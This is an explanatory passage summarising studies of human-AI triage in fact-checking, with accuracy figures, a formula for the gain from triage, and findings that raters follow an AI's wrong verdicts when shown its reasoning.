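*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested triage on 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. An AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. People judged the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less.

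| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Triage, people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Triage, people with the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. The benefit of triage is

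gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on them)

Without help, the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points. It may be slightly smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using results from the same sentences.

Triage can't correct the AI's confident mistakes, because those sentences never reach a person. These figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, about 125 of them confidently. When people had the AI's evidence, they misjudged only about 43 of the sentences they received, so roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were the AI's confident ones. Only a better detector would reduce those, and each one it avoided would lower the final number of mistakes by one.

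### Do trained staff rely on the AI too?

Detectors that work behind the scenes can still mislead people, because moderators and raters can follow an AI when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing an AI's work to people judging uncertain sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did better when it was right but worse when it was wrong, and showed no clear gain overall.

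Search results and quotations without a verdict worked better. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than when they worked alone.

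*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on other tasks. People judged 122 items on which an AI had low confidence. Help based on the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the help did not significantly raise accuracy, and people often adopted the AI's wrong answers.

Organisations can do more about this with staff than with readers. They can hide the verdict until staff have made their own judgement, test staff on items with known answers, and have colleagues check the result. Some of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed already work this way, and at one organisation the whole team has to agree before an article appears. Triage also limits how many decisions depend on how people use the AI. In Jain and colleagues' test, people judged only 15% of the sentences.
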